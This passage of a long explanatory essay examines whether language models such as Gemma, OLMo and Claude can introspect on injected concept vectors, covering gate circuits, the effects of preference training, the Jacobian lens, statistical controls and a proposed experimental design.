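so if one injection raises "yes", the other must lower it. Yet in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of success concepts, both injections led Gemma to report a thought. Among 1,000 pairs of failure concepts, this happened in only 3.2%.

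A linear push can't fully explain the result. Compression could still play a part, since it moves a firm "no" towards uncertainty whichever way the vector points. But if compression depended only on the size of the disturbance, it should have affected the failure pairs about as much. Gemma responds to disturbances along some axes but responds little to those along others.

Concepts whose vectors point along d also tend to be those whose vectors most directly raise the score of their own name (a rank correlation of 0.605). These concepts have a high w·v, which makes them easy to translate, so the correlation makes it harder to separate detection from translation. Macar and colleagues say that further tests ruled out both this alignment with output words and the vector's length as explanations for detection. The raw concept vectors also predicted only 44% of the variation in detection rates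 between concepts, while the activity they caused in later layers predicted 62%, which suggests that detection depends partly on how the model processes the vector after it is added.

### From an injected vector to "yes"

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the activation at each position separately. Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without injection. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its output from an injection trial into a control trial. Removing a whole layer of attention had very little effect on detection.

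To see inside the MLPs, they used transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained stand-in for an MLP that breaks its work into a large number of features, most of them inactive at any given moment. For each feature, they calculated how far it pushes the answer towards "yes" at the last token of the prompt:

push = a × f·(w_yes − w_no)

Here a is the feature's activity, f is the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream, and the two w's are the scoring vectors for "yes" and "no". The 200 features with the most negative push, those that push the answer most strongly towards "no", were called gates.

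The top-ranked gate is in layer 45. It is most active when nothing has been injected, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted. A graph of its activity against injection strength therefore looks like an upside-down V.

No single feature can compute that shape from the injected vector alone. A feature adds up its inputs and switches on above some threshold, so along any one axis its activity can rise or fall but can't peak in the middle. Other features upstream have to respond to each direction first. Macar and colleagues call these evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they are most common in layer 38, just after the injection. Some are obviously related to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to the granite vector. Others respond to interjections and abrupt turns in informal writing.

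An invented example with two carriers shows how the parts fit together. Let x be the size of the injection along some axis, negative if the experimenter subtracts the vector:

c₁ = max(0, x)

c₂ = max(0, −x)

G = max(0, 5 − c₁ − c₂)

z_yes − z_no = 2 − G

Without injection, neither carrier is active, the gate G is 5, and "yes" is 3 logits below "no", which gives "yes" a 5% chance. An injection of 5 in either direction lowers the gate to 0 and raises the chance of "yes" to 88%. These are the recogniser's numbers from the earlier toy example. The variable u rises as G falls, with u = 1 − G/5.

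### Testing each link

Macar and colleagues tested the chain by overwriting features with the values they had on another kind of trial.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Injection trial, carriers reset to control values | The top gate becomes roughly twice as active |
| Injection trial, gates reset to control values | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Control trial, gates set to injection values | Detection rises to at most 25.1% |
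| Injection trial with a prefilled claim of detection, gates reset | Correct naming falls from 57.7% to 46.2% |

The link from the gates to the answer has the best support, because changing the gates in either direction changes the answer. Restoring them removes most detections, and lowering them produces false detections on trials where nothing was injected. With the gates restored, the model can still name the concept fairly well, so the concept must mostly reach the answer by another route.

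The carriers' role is harder to establish. Resetting them releases the gate, but the researchers selected them partly because they suppress it, so this result is less surprising than it looks. Resetting only the top-ranked carriers lowered detection modestly, and copying them into control trials had little effect. The researchers' explanation is that each carrier supplies a little evidence and no small group is essential. This is plausible, but it makes the first half of the circuit difficult to test.

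Zou and colleagues object that a transcoder only approximates the model, so its features may not match the model's actual computation. They also distrust using a second model to grade free-form answers. In their own experiments, only 32 attention heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, largely determined whether a model named a position. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no attention head that mattered much on its own.

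Two differences in method could reconcile these results. Zou and colleagues altered one earlier token, so attention had to carry the information to the position where the answer begins. In Lindsey's procedure, the vector is also present at that final position, where an MLP can process it directly. Zou and colleagues also chose their heads as a group, which can reveal an effect that disappears when only one head is removed and others compensate.

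Whether a model notices a concept seems to depend more on how the network reads the disturbance than on how large it is. In their measurements, concepts that the models located well changed the heads' keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as concepts they located poorly, but those changes aligned 1.20 to 1.80 times better with the heads' queries. The models also rarely located out-of-place concept words that the researchers put into the text without any injection.

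### What training contributes

Gemma's base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, can't do the task. It reported a thought on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at strengths up to 4. The top gate's upside-down V is also much weaker in the base model.

The published snapshots of OLMo-3.1-32B narrow down when the ability appears. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still reported thoughts more often without an injection than with one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) was the first stage after which the model had close to zero false positives and still detected some injections. To find out which part of DPO was responsible, Macar and colleagues further trained the fine-tuned model in several ways, each using 5,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

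| Further training | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO without the usual frozen copy of the model for comparison | +12.8 points |
| DPO with the pairs shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Imitating only the better answers | −13.5 points |
| DPO with better and worse reversed | −21.8 points |

Discrimination evidently depends on the contrast between a better and a worse answer. The subject of the answers hardly matters, since training on any one area of the data produced some discrimination and leaving any one out did not destroy it. The negative scores need careful interpretation because the grader counted garbled answers as no detection, so injection can lower the rate of "yes" just by garbling the text.

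Macar and colleagues don't know why preference training has this effect. One guess is that it trains the model to answer doubtful claims with a firm "no", and that an injection needs such a default answer to disturb. The base model may carry much of the same information about an injection but lack a stable answer for it to change. Comparing logit shifts on injection and control trials in the base model would help test this guess.

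Another part of post-training reduces detection. Earlier research found that chat models stop refusing requests when one direction is removed from their activations. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0.0% to 7.3%. The rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models gave similar results.

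The rise from 10.8% to 63.8% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 15. The same factor would raise a false positive rate of about 0.5% to 7.3%. So if the ordinary model's actual false positive rate was near 0.5%, removing refusal raised the odds of "yes" by a similar factor on both kinds of trial. If the rate was lower, the odds of a false positive rose by more than the odds of a true one. Either way, the gain need not mean that the model became better at detection. It looks more as if the model already distinguished the two kinds of trial, but its trained reluctance kept both answers at "no". The gate remains after refusal is removed, so the two are separate obstacles to a "yes".

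Macar and colleagues got an even larger gain by training one constant vector that they added to the model's activations on every trial. On 100 concepts held out from training, detection rose by 74.7 points with no false positives. A constant vector can't carry information about whether a given trial contains an injection, so that information must come from the rest of the network. This is better evidence for an existing ability than Rivera and Africa's fine-tuning, which changed the model's weights. It is weaker evidence about this particular circuit, because with the vector in place the top gate contributed less and later features contributed more.

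### Noticing, or losing a default?

Whether all this amounts to a metacognitive representation depends on what a falling gate represents.

There is a good case that the circuit's signal represents a fact about the model's own state. Carriers for contents as different as granite, bread and constellations converge on the same few gates. The network therefore turns many intrusions into one signal that doesn't name any of them, which is what the indirect question seemed to require. The signal responds selectively, not just to the size of an intrusion. Resetting the gates removes most reports but leaves most of the naming intact, so the circuit has some of the separability that Singh and colleagues look for in a second-order process. For Lindsey, registering that something is unusual could be enough.

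Against this reading, many of the gates are also active in ordinary text, just before or during negative answers to questions of all kinds, so "answer no here" describes them more naturally than "nothing has intruded". No feature seems to produce the "yes" directly. When the researchers reset the 200 features that most favour "yes", detection barely changed. The model apparently says "yes" because the gates have stopped pushing it towards "no". The top gate's activity also correlates strongly with the strength of the injection (−0.85) but only weakly with whether the model reports it (−0.23). A feature tuned to normal activations might well weaken when anything pushes them far enough out of their usual range, without representing anything about the model.

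On present evidence, the opposing case describes the gates better, though it understates the carriers' role. Gemma responds selectively and nonlinearly to injected concepts, which is more than a bias towards "yes". But this response affects the answer by switching off a default "no". Lindsey had suggested that narrow circuits of this sort might be "piggybacking on non-introspective mechanisms", and a general-purpose "no" is a good candidate for one.

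To separate the two readings, an experimenter could inject the same vectors while asking a factual question that Gemma answers "no" about as firmly as the question about injected thoughts. If the gates' activation fell as much as it does with the question about injected thoughts, the gates would be a default "no" that any suitable disturbance can override. If the gates stayed active, the carriers' effect would depend on the model being asked about itself, and it would be fair to call this recognition.

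### A workspace for words

Anthropic's July 2026 research on Claude concerns the other half of Lindsey's question, the part about content. It takes its name from global workspace theory. In this account of the human brain, many specialised processes run unconsciously, and information becomes available for report and reasoning once the brain broadcasts it widely. Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude has something that works similarly.

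The evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, which finds a vector for each word Claude might say next. In the first bread vector example, which ignored the layers in between, the score for "bread" changed by α(w·v). The lens approximates those layers by their average effect, a matrix J, so the change becomes roughly α(w·Jv). The "J-space" consists of activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these word vectors, typically no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations.

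The small J-space part of a concept vector largely determines what Claude reports. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector, Claude said "rugby". Across many such categories, swapping only the J-space part of ordinary concept vectors put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the rest of the vector did so in 5% of trials, and in none once the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

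These word-like representations can affect Claude's answers even when Claude doesn't say the words. Anthropic describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the text. In another case, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which language Claude said a passage was in, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

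Translation, at least in Claude, is more sophisticated than the bread example suggested. The concept is in a format that many parts of the network can use, and Claude reads it out when a content question calls for it. This is still translation, because Claude can say "soccer" without representing the fact that it was thinking about soccer.

Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best relay J-space content between tokens. Switching them off cut the rate at which Claude reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it. Because the reply already included a claim to have detected a thought, this result, too, shows only how the concept gets from the question to the answer.

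### Looking for noticing in the workspace

Some of the words the lens finds look like reactions. When the researchers wrote the start of Claude's reply so that it chose an option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly just afterwards. It was much weaker in the base model, and also when the prefilled choice was a factual mistake or went against somebody else's preference. Claude rarely voiced the objection, and in 88% of cases it argued for the option it had been given. The "BUT" signals a conflict without identifying what the conflict is about, rather like a "yes" to an indirect question. However, the conflict is between Claude's preferences and words already in its reply, so it doesn't show that Claude notices a hidden state.

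The experiment on suppressed thoughts comes closer, because the copied sentence gives no sign of the forbidden concept. Words beginning with "fail" reached the lens's top five on 93% of trials in the finished model and 17% in the base model. For "damn", the figures were 82% and 30%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but they haven't shown that the failure causes the words. The forbidden concept became active on nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successful suppressions to compare with. If the instruction alone produces the words, the difference between the models shows only that post-training strengthened the association between the two.

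More generally, they find that explicit representations of thinking, such as "thinking" and "focused", appear in the J-space but are "not the norm". They leave open whether the J-space holds representations of Claude's states or just first-order content in a more accessible form. Anthropic likewise describes "traces of metacognition" that it can't yet explain.

The lens may also be the wrong tool for this question, because it returns a list of separate words without showing how they relate. If "thought" and "bread" both appeared just before an unprompted "yes", Claude might be representing either a thought about bread or bread in a conversation about thoughts.

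## Which control rules out which explanation

At least seven things other than recognition can lead a model to report an injected thought, and most experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested only one or two of them. The table shows which of these explanations each of the main controls excludes or weakens. Every column assumes the experimenter also runs control trials, because without them even the answers to a well-worded question are uninformative. "Excludes" means a report that persists under the control can't be explained that way. "Weakens" means the explanation remains possible only with extra assumptions, and a dash means the control has no bearing on it.

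| Rival explanation | Indirect question | Answer scored at its first token | Factual questions, logit shifts compared | False questions in the same format | Free topic after "no" | Odd prompt, no injection | Training known to lack injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Excludes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Inference from the model's own text | – | Excludes | – | – | – | – | – |
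| Yes-bias on any question | – | – | Excludes | Excludes | – | – | – |
| Bias towards this prompt format | – | – | – | Excludes | – | – | – |
| Inclination to mention the concept | – | – | – | Weakens | Weakens | – | – |
| General sensitivity to oddity | – | – | – | – | – | Weakens | – |
| Trained response | – | – | – | – | – | – | Excludes |
| Used by | Lindsey | Zou and colleagues | *Introspection or entropy?*; *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* | Lederman and Mahowald | Lindsey; Macar and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Macar and colleagues, on OLMo |

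Most of the cells are dashes because researchers usually built a control to answer one objection. The false questions rule out the most explanations. If a model says "yes" about its own thoughts but not about a cow's, neither a general yes-bias nor a readiness to accept whatever the prompt describes can explain the difference. The gap also counts against an inclination to mention the concept, since "Yes, the cow is thinking about bread" would mention bread too. But Lederman and Mahowald counted "yes" answers to the question about the cow instead of comparing corrected logit shifts, so their version doesn't fully support what the table lists for the method.

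Opus 4.1 kept reporting injected thoughts even when it could answer "no" and then talk about any topic. Qwen3-235B, at some layers, answered "yes" about itself more often than about a cow. These results can't be combined as if one model had passed both controls, because the models, prompts and layers all differed.

Scoring the first token rules out the possibility that the model inferred its state from its own text, but only because the model hasn't written any yet. When an experiment needs a longer answer, researchers can instead use the third-party test that Song and colleagues proposed.

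A trained response is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out from behaviour alone. Rivera and Africa's fine-tuned models learned to respond directly to an injected vector with "yes", and a model that had learned this could in principle pass every behavioural control in the table. An experimenter can rule out this explanation only by knowing what the developers trained the model on.

### What zero false positives allows

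If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent control trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives about 3% for 100 trials, 6% for 50 and 10% for 30, or roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

These limits strongly affect how much evidence a "yes" provides. If the detection rate is 20% and 100 control trials produce no false positives, a "yes" is at least 6.7 times as likely on an injection trial as on a control trial. With 30 such control trials, it may be only about twice as likely. One false positive in 100 control trials raises the limit from 3% to 4.7%, and getting the limit below 1% takes 299 control trials with no false positives.

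The formula treats each trial as an independent sample, but repeated runs of one prompt put a bound only on the rate for that prompt, not for a paraphrase. If the model is set to always choose the most likely token, 100 runs of the same text give the same output and count as one trial. In the image study, a paraphrase made Gemma's rare false reports common, which is a good reason to use new texts for control trials.

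The same arithmetic applies when an experiment finds no detections. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports 400 unsuccessful injection trials under its strict rule, so the true success rate under that rule could still be as high as about 0.75%.

### Leaving out garbled answers

Strong injections garble some answers, and the detection rate depends on how the experimenter counts those answers. Suppose 100 injection trials give 20 clear "yes" answers, 20 clear "no" answers and 60 garbled ones. Leaving out the garbled answers gives a detection rate of 50%, and counting them as "no" gives 20%. If each garbled answer hid a definite "yes" or "no", the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

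Excluding garbled answers biases the measured rate of "yes" answers if one kind of answer is garbled more often than the other. "Yes" answers may be garbled more often, because a model that says "yes" usually goes on to describe something, which gives the text more chances to become incoherent. Suppose a model would say "yes" on 30 trials out of 100. If half of the "yes" answers and a tenth of the "no" answers are garbled, 15 "yes" and 63 "no" answers remain, and the measured rate is 19%. If the two garbling rates are swapped, the measured rate is 44%.

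A second problem is that the detection rate is imprecise when few usable trials remain. Under Lederman and Mahowald's 5% rule for coherent answers, 100 trials might leave five usable ones. If three of those five answers are "yes", the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%.

An experimenter can avoid most of this by reading the logits at the first token, before the model has generated any text that could be garbled. If that isn't possible, it is best to use strengths at which nearly every answer is coherent and to report how many answers to each question were garbled. Otherwise, a difference between the detection question and a control question could come from excluding more answers to one than to the other.

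### Sensitivity and willingness

A model can detect more injections because it is better at distinguishing trials with an injection from trials without one, or because it answers "yes" more readily. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

The theory supposes that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. Injection moves the whole curve upwards. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them:

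d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 2% gives about −2.

Suppose an experimenter tries a cautious and an encouraging prompt on the same model:

| Prompt | Detection rate | False positive rate | Difference | d′ | c |
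|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 2% | 38 points | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| Encouraging | 84% | 21% | 63 points | 1.80 | −0.09 |

The encouraging prompt more than doubles the detection rate, but only by lowering the model's criterion for reporting an injection. The model gets no better at telling injection trials from control trials. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, as Macar and colleagues did to compare training methods, would have made the encouraging prompt look much better.

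d′ can't be calculated when the experimenter sees no false positives, because z(0) is minus infinity. This matters for interpreting Macar and colleagues' removal of the refusal direction from Gemma, after which d′ was 1.81. The unaltered model gave no false positives, so its d′ depends on its unknown true rate of false positives. If that rate was 0.5%, d′ was 1.34 and the change improved the model's sensitivity. If it was 0.1%, d′ was 1.85 and the change affected only the model's willingness to say "yes". Excluding a rate of 0.5% would take about 600 control trials without a false positive.

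A high d′ doesn't rule out a yes-bias caused by the injection itself. The criterion describes a readiness to say "yes" that is the same on every trial. A bias caused by injection is absent on control trials, so the formula counts it as sensitivity. The experimenter therefore also has to calculate d′ for a false question in the same format. If injection raised "yes" answers about a cow's thoughts from 2% to 30%, d′ for that question would be 1.53, and most of the cautious prompt's 1.80 would have nothing to do with the model's own state.

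### "Were you guessing?"

Researchers who study human metacognition apply signal detection theory both to a person's performance on a task, such as saying whether a faint pattern was present, and to that person's judgement of whether the answer was right. Stephen Fleming and Hakwan Lau distinguish the two in *How to measure metacognition* (2014). Someone who noticed the pattern should be more confident after correct answers than after wrong ones, while someone who was guessing has no basis for a difference, however often the guesses are right.

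Applied to a language model, the first task could be to pick the injected concept from a list of ten, and the follow-up question could be "Were you guessing?" This too is an indirect question, since the right answer doesn't name the concept. Suppose that two models each pick correctly on 40 trials out of 100:

| Model | "Not guessing" after 40 correct picks | "Not guessing" after 60 wrong picks |
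|---|---|---|
| A | 30 (75%) | 15 (25%) |
| B | 30 (75%) | 45 (75%) |

Model B expresses confidence more often overall, but only Model A's confidence indicates whether its answer is right. In Fleming and Lau's terms, metacognitive bias is the overall level of confidence, and metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. An experimenter who looked at confidence only after correct answers would rate the two models the same.

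Comparing percentages like these is flawed because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more easily when the first task is easier. Fleming and Lau therefore favour a measure called meta-d′, the d′ that would produce the observed pattern of confidence if the person judged each answer using all the evidence behind it and nothing else. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the person's efficiency. Someone with a d′ of 1.8 and a meta-d′ of 0.9 has an efficiency of 0.5, so much of the evidence behind their answers did not inform their confidence.

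With a language model, the follow-up needs one more control, because the model can read its own pick. If the model tends to choose "apple" when it has no basis for choosing, as Qwen does, it could treat every "apple" as a guess without consulting any internal state. Anyone who had seen a few dozen of its answers could do the same. By the standard of Song and colleagues, the model's confidence counts only to the extent that it predicts errors better than that person could.

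Even then, the model could express confidence without representing whether it had guessed. A strong injection might separately make the correct pick and the answer "not guessing" more likely. The experimenter should therefore compare correct and wrong picks from injections at the same layer and strength, and ideally of the same concept.

### One test from start to finish

The following design combines most of these controls in a single test and would suit any chat model whose activations and logits the experimenter can access.

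The user's first message describes four switches, each on in half of the trials. One adds a thought to the model's processing of a short passage. Another does the same to a second copy of the model, which reads the same passage. A third connects the model to a camera, and the fourth swaps a word in the passage for one that doesn't fit. The passage follows, perhaps a recipe or a local news item, and the model's scripted reply is "Ok." The second message asks about only one switch, for example "Did I add a thought to your processing of the passage?"

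Because the text is identical up to that last line, the questions can't differ in the length of the prompt or in how much the model has read about injection. The experimenter never connects a camera or alters the second copy. That leaves three kinds of trial:

| Trial | Thought in your processing? | Thought in the copy's processing? | Camera? | Swapped word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean passage | No | No | No | No |
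| Concept vector added | Yes | No | No | No |
| One word swapped | No | No | No | Yes |

The message also says that a "yes" will end the conversation, but after a "no" the model may write about anything. An inclination to bring up bread should therefore make the model more likely to answer "no".

Injection covers every token of the passage and no others, so it does not act directly on the activations at the question or the answer. The experimenter chooses the layer and strength using 50 concepts and a set of passages that are not used again. The best setting gives the largest gap between the model's shift towards "yes" when asked about itself and its shift when asked about the copy.

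The test uses 50 new concepts, each in six passages. Each of these 300 passages also appears in a clean version and a version with a swapped word. The experimenter runs every version with all four questions, for a total of 3,600 runs, and reads the logits for "yes" and "no" at the first token without letting the model generate any text. If "no" has the higher logit on the detection question for all 300 clean passages, the false positive rate for passages of this kind is below about 1%.

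For each concept, the result is the shift on the question about the model's own processing minus the shift on the question about the copy. Before subtracting, the experimenter needs to correct both shifts for their starting points. The experimenter can estimate this correction by putting a few dozen ordinary questions, from very easy to doubtful, in the same place after the passage and measuring how far injection shifts the answers.

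The six passages for one concept share a vector, so they aren't independent results, and the experimenter averages them to get one number for each of the 50 concepts. If those numbers have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the standard error of their mean is 2/√50, or 0.28, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.57 to either side. A mean of 1.5 would then show that the factor by which injection multiplies the odds of "yes" is 2.5 to 8 times as large for the question about the model itself as for the question about the copy.

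The experimenter should write down in advance what would count against recognition. A reasonable rule is to count the result against it if the upper end of the interval lies below 0.7, because an advantage that small would at most double the odds. A mean near zero would meet this rule, and so would a large shift on every question, as expected from a bias. If answers to the camera question shift as much as answers to the question about the model's own processing, the model may have become ready to accept any claim about itself. If a swapped word makes the model report an added thought as often as a vector does, sensitivity to oddity is the better explanation.

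A failure is informative only if the model could have succeeded. The model should at least say "yes" when a word has been swapped, since a model that can't do so has trouble telling the switches apart. There must also be some sign that the concept was still available when the model received the question.

Separate naming runs test whether the model recognizes the added concept or only translates it. They use the same passages and injections, but end by showing ten concepts in random order and asking which one the experimenter added. In comparison runs, the last line asks which of the ten the model likes best. If the model recognizes the added concept, it should pick that concept more often when asked which one was added than when asked which it likes best. If it doesn't, the concept is available, but naming it is only translation. In the naming runs, the experimenter can then ask, "Were you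 guessing?" Detection is tested first, in separate runs, so that a wrong name can't turn a correct "yes" into a failure.

Even if a model passed, it could have been trained to give that response, or a narrow trigger could have changed its answer without representing anything about the model. The experimenter would need the training records to rule out the first explanation, and somebody would have to trace the circuit, as Macar and colleagues did in Gemma, to rule out the second.

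### Shiller's survey and the laboratories

Outside researchers can run such a test only on open models, since companies with private models don't let them alter activations. In *LLM Introspection* (2026), Derek Shiller, who raised the playwright objection in 2025, reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much several explanations that don't involve introspection could account for. Eleos AI, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, published the results on 4 December 2026.

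Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like metacognitive access. Shiller thinks these factors generally undermine the case for introspection in language models, but that definitive conclusions are not yet possible.

A model's picture of itself as an AI may lead it to deny having any mental states. In signal detection terms, such a model has a high criterion for answering "yes", so its "no" is weak evidence of low sensitivity. Two models that register injections equally well could have very different detection rates because their developers trained them to talk about themselves differently. Ranking models by detection rate would then be close to meaningless.

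Shiller's conclusion depends on the explicit assumption that we shouldn't take it for granted that current training methods are likely to produce introspection. To see how much this matters, suppose the evidence is three times as likely if a model introspects as it is if some other factor produced the answers. Someone who initially gave introspection a 10% probability should then raise it to 25%, while someone who started at 50% should raise it to 75%.

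There are decent grounds for starting with a low probability that a model can notice its internal states. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text that other people wrote, and reading its own activations doesn't obviously help with that. Post-training mostly rewards answers that people like or that a program can check. But training often produces abilities that nobody aimed for, and a mechanism that flags concepts that don't fit the conversation could help a model read ordinary text. A low starting probability seems more reasonable for the claim that a model represents its own thoughts than for the claim that it is simply sensitive to anomalies.

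Some researchers are more favourable. Lindsey maintains that current models have "some functional introspective awareness", while stressing that it is highly unreliable and depends on context. When Anthropic first released the work in 2025, Lindsey said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed* that "the model has this one step of meta". The argument for the indirect question depends on that same extra step. Macar and colleagues think that models have more of the ability than the usual prompts bring out. If they are right, some of the messiness in the results comes from how the models are prompted. Singh and colleagues are closer to Shiller and argue that recent positive conclusions go beyond the evidence.

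In Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), published a month before the survey, Ben Brubaker writes that Lindsey's result "looked a lot like introspection", but places it in a dispute that began long before language models. Some philosophers and psychologists think introspection is closely related to consciousness, others think it is an elaborate illusion, and researchers have trouble even agreeing on a definition. Part of the disagreement over Claude is therefore about what "introspection" should mean, which no control can settle.

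The part about evidence is easier to settle, at least for a company with access to the model's activations. Shiller says that the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only the leading companies can test directly. Since other factors can produce similar answers in open models, Shiller says researchers with special access must show that their models "truly are different".

Opus 4.1 may not say "yes" for the same reasons as an open model with a hundredth of the training, since similar answers can have different causes. But given the open models' results, we can no longer argue that a "yes" on injection trials and a "no" on control trials would be hard to explain without introspection.

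Anthropic could start by publishing Opus 4.1's logit shifts on the unrelated questions Lindsey asked, since only its researchers can read the model's logits. It could also ask Opus 4.1 about another model's thoughts, using the layer where Opus 4.1's own detections were best.
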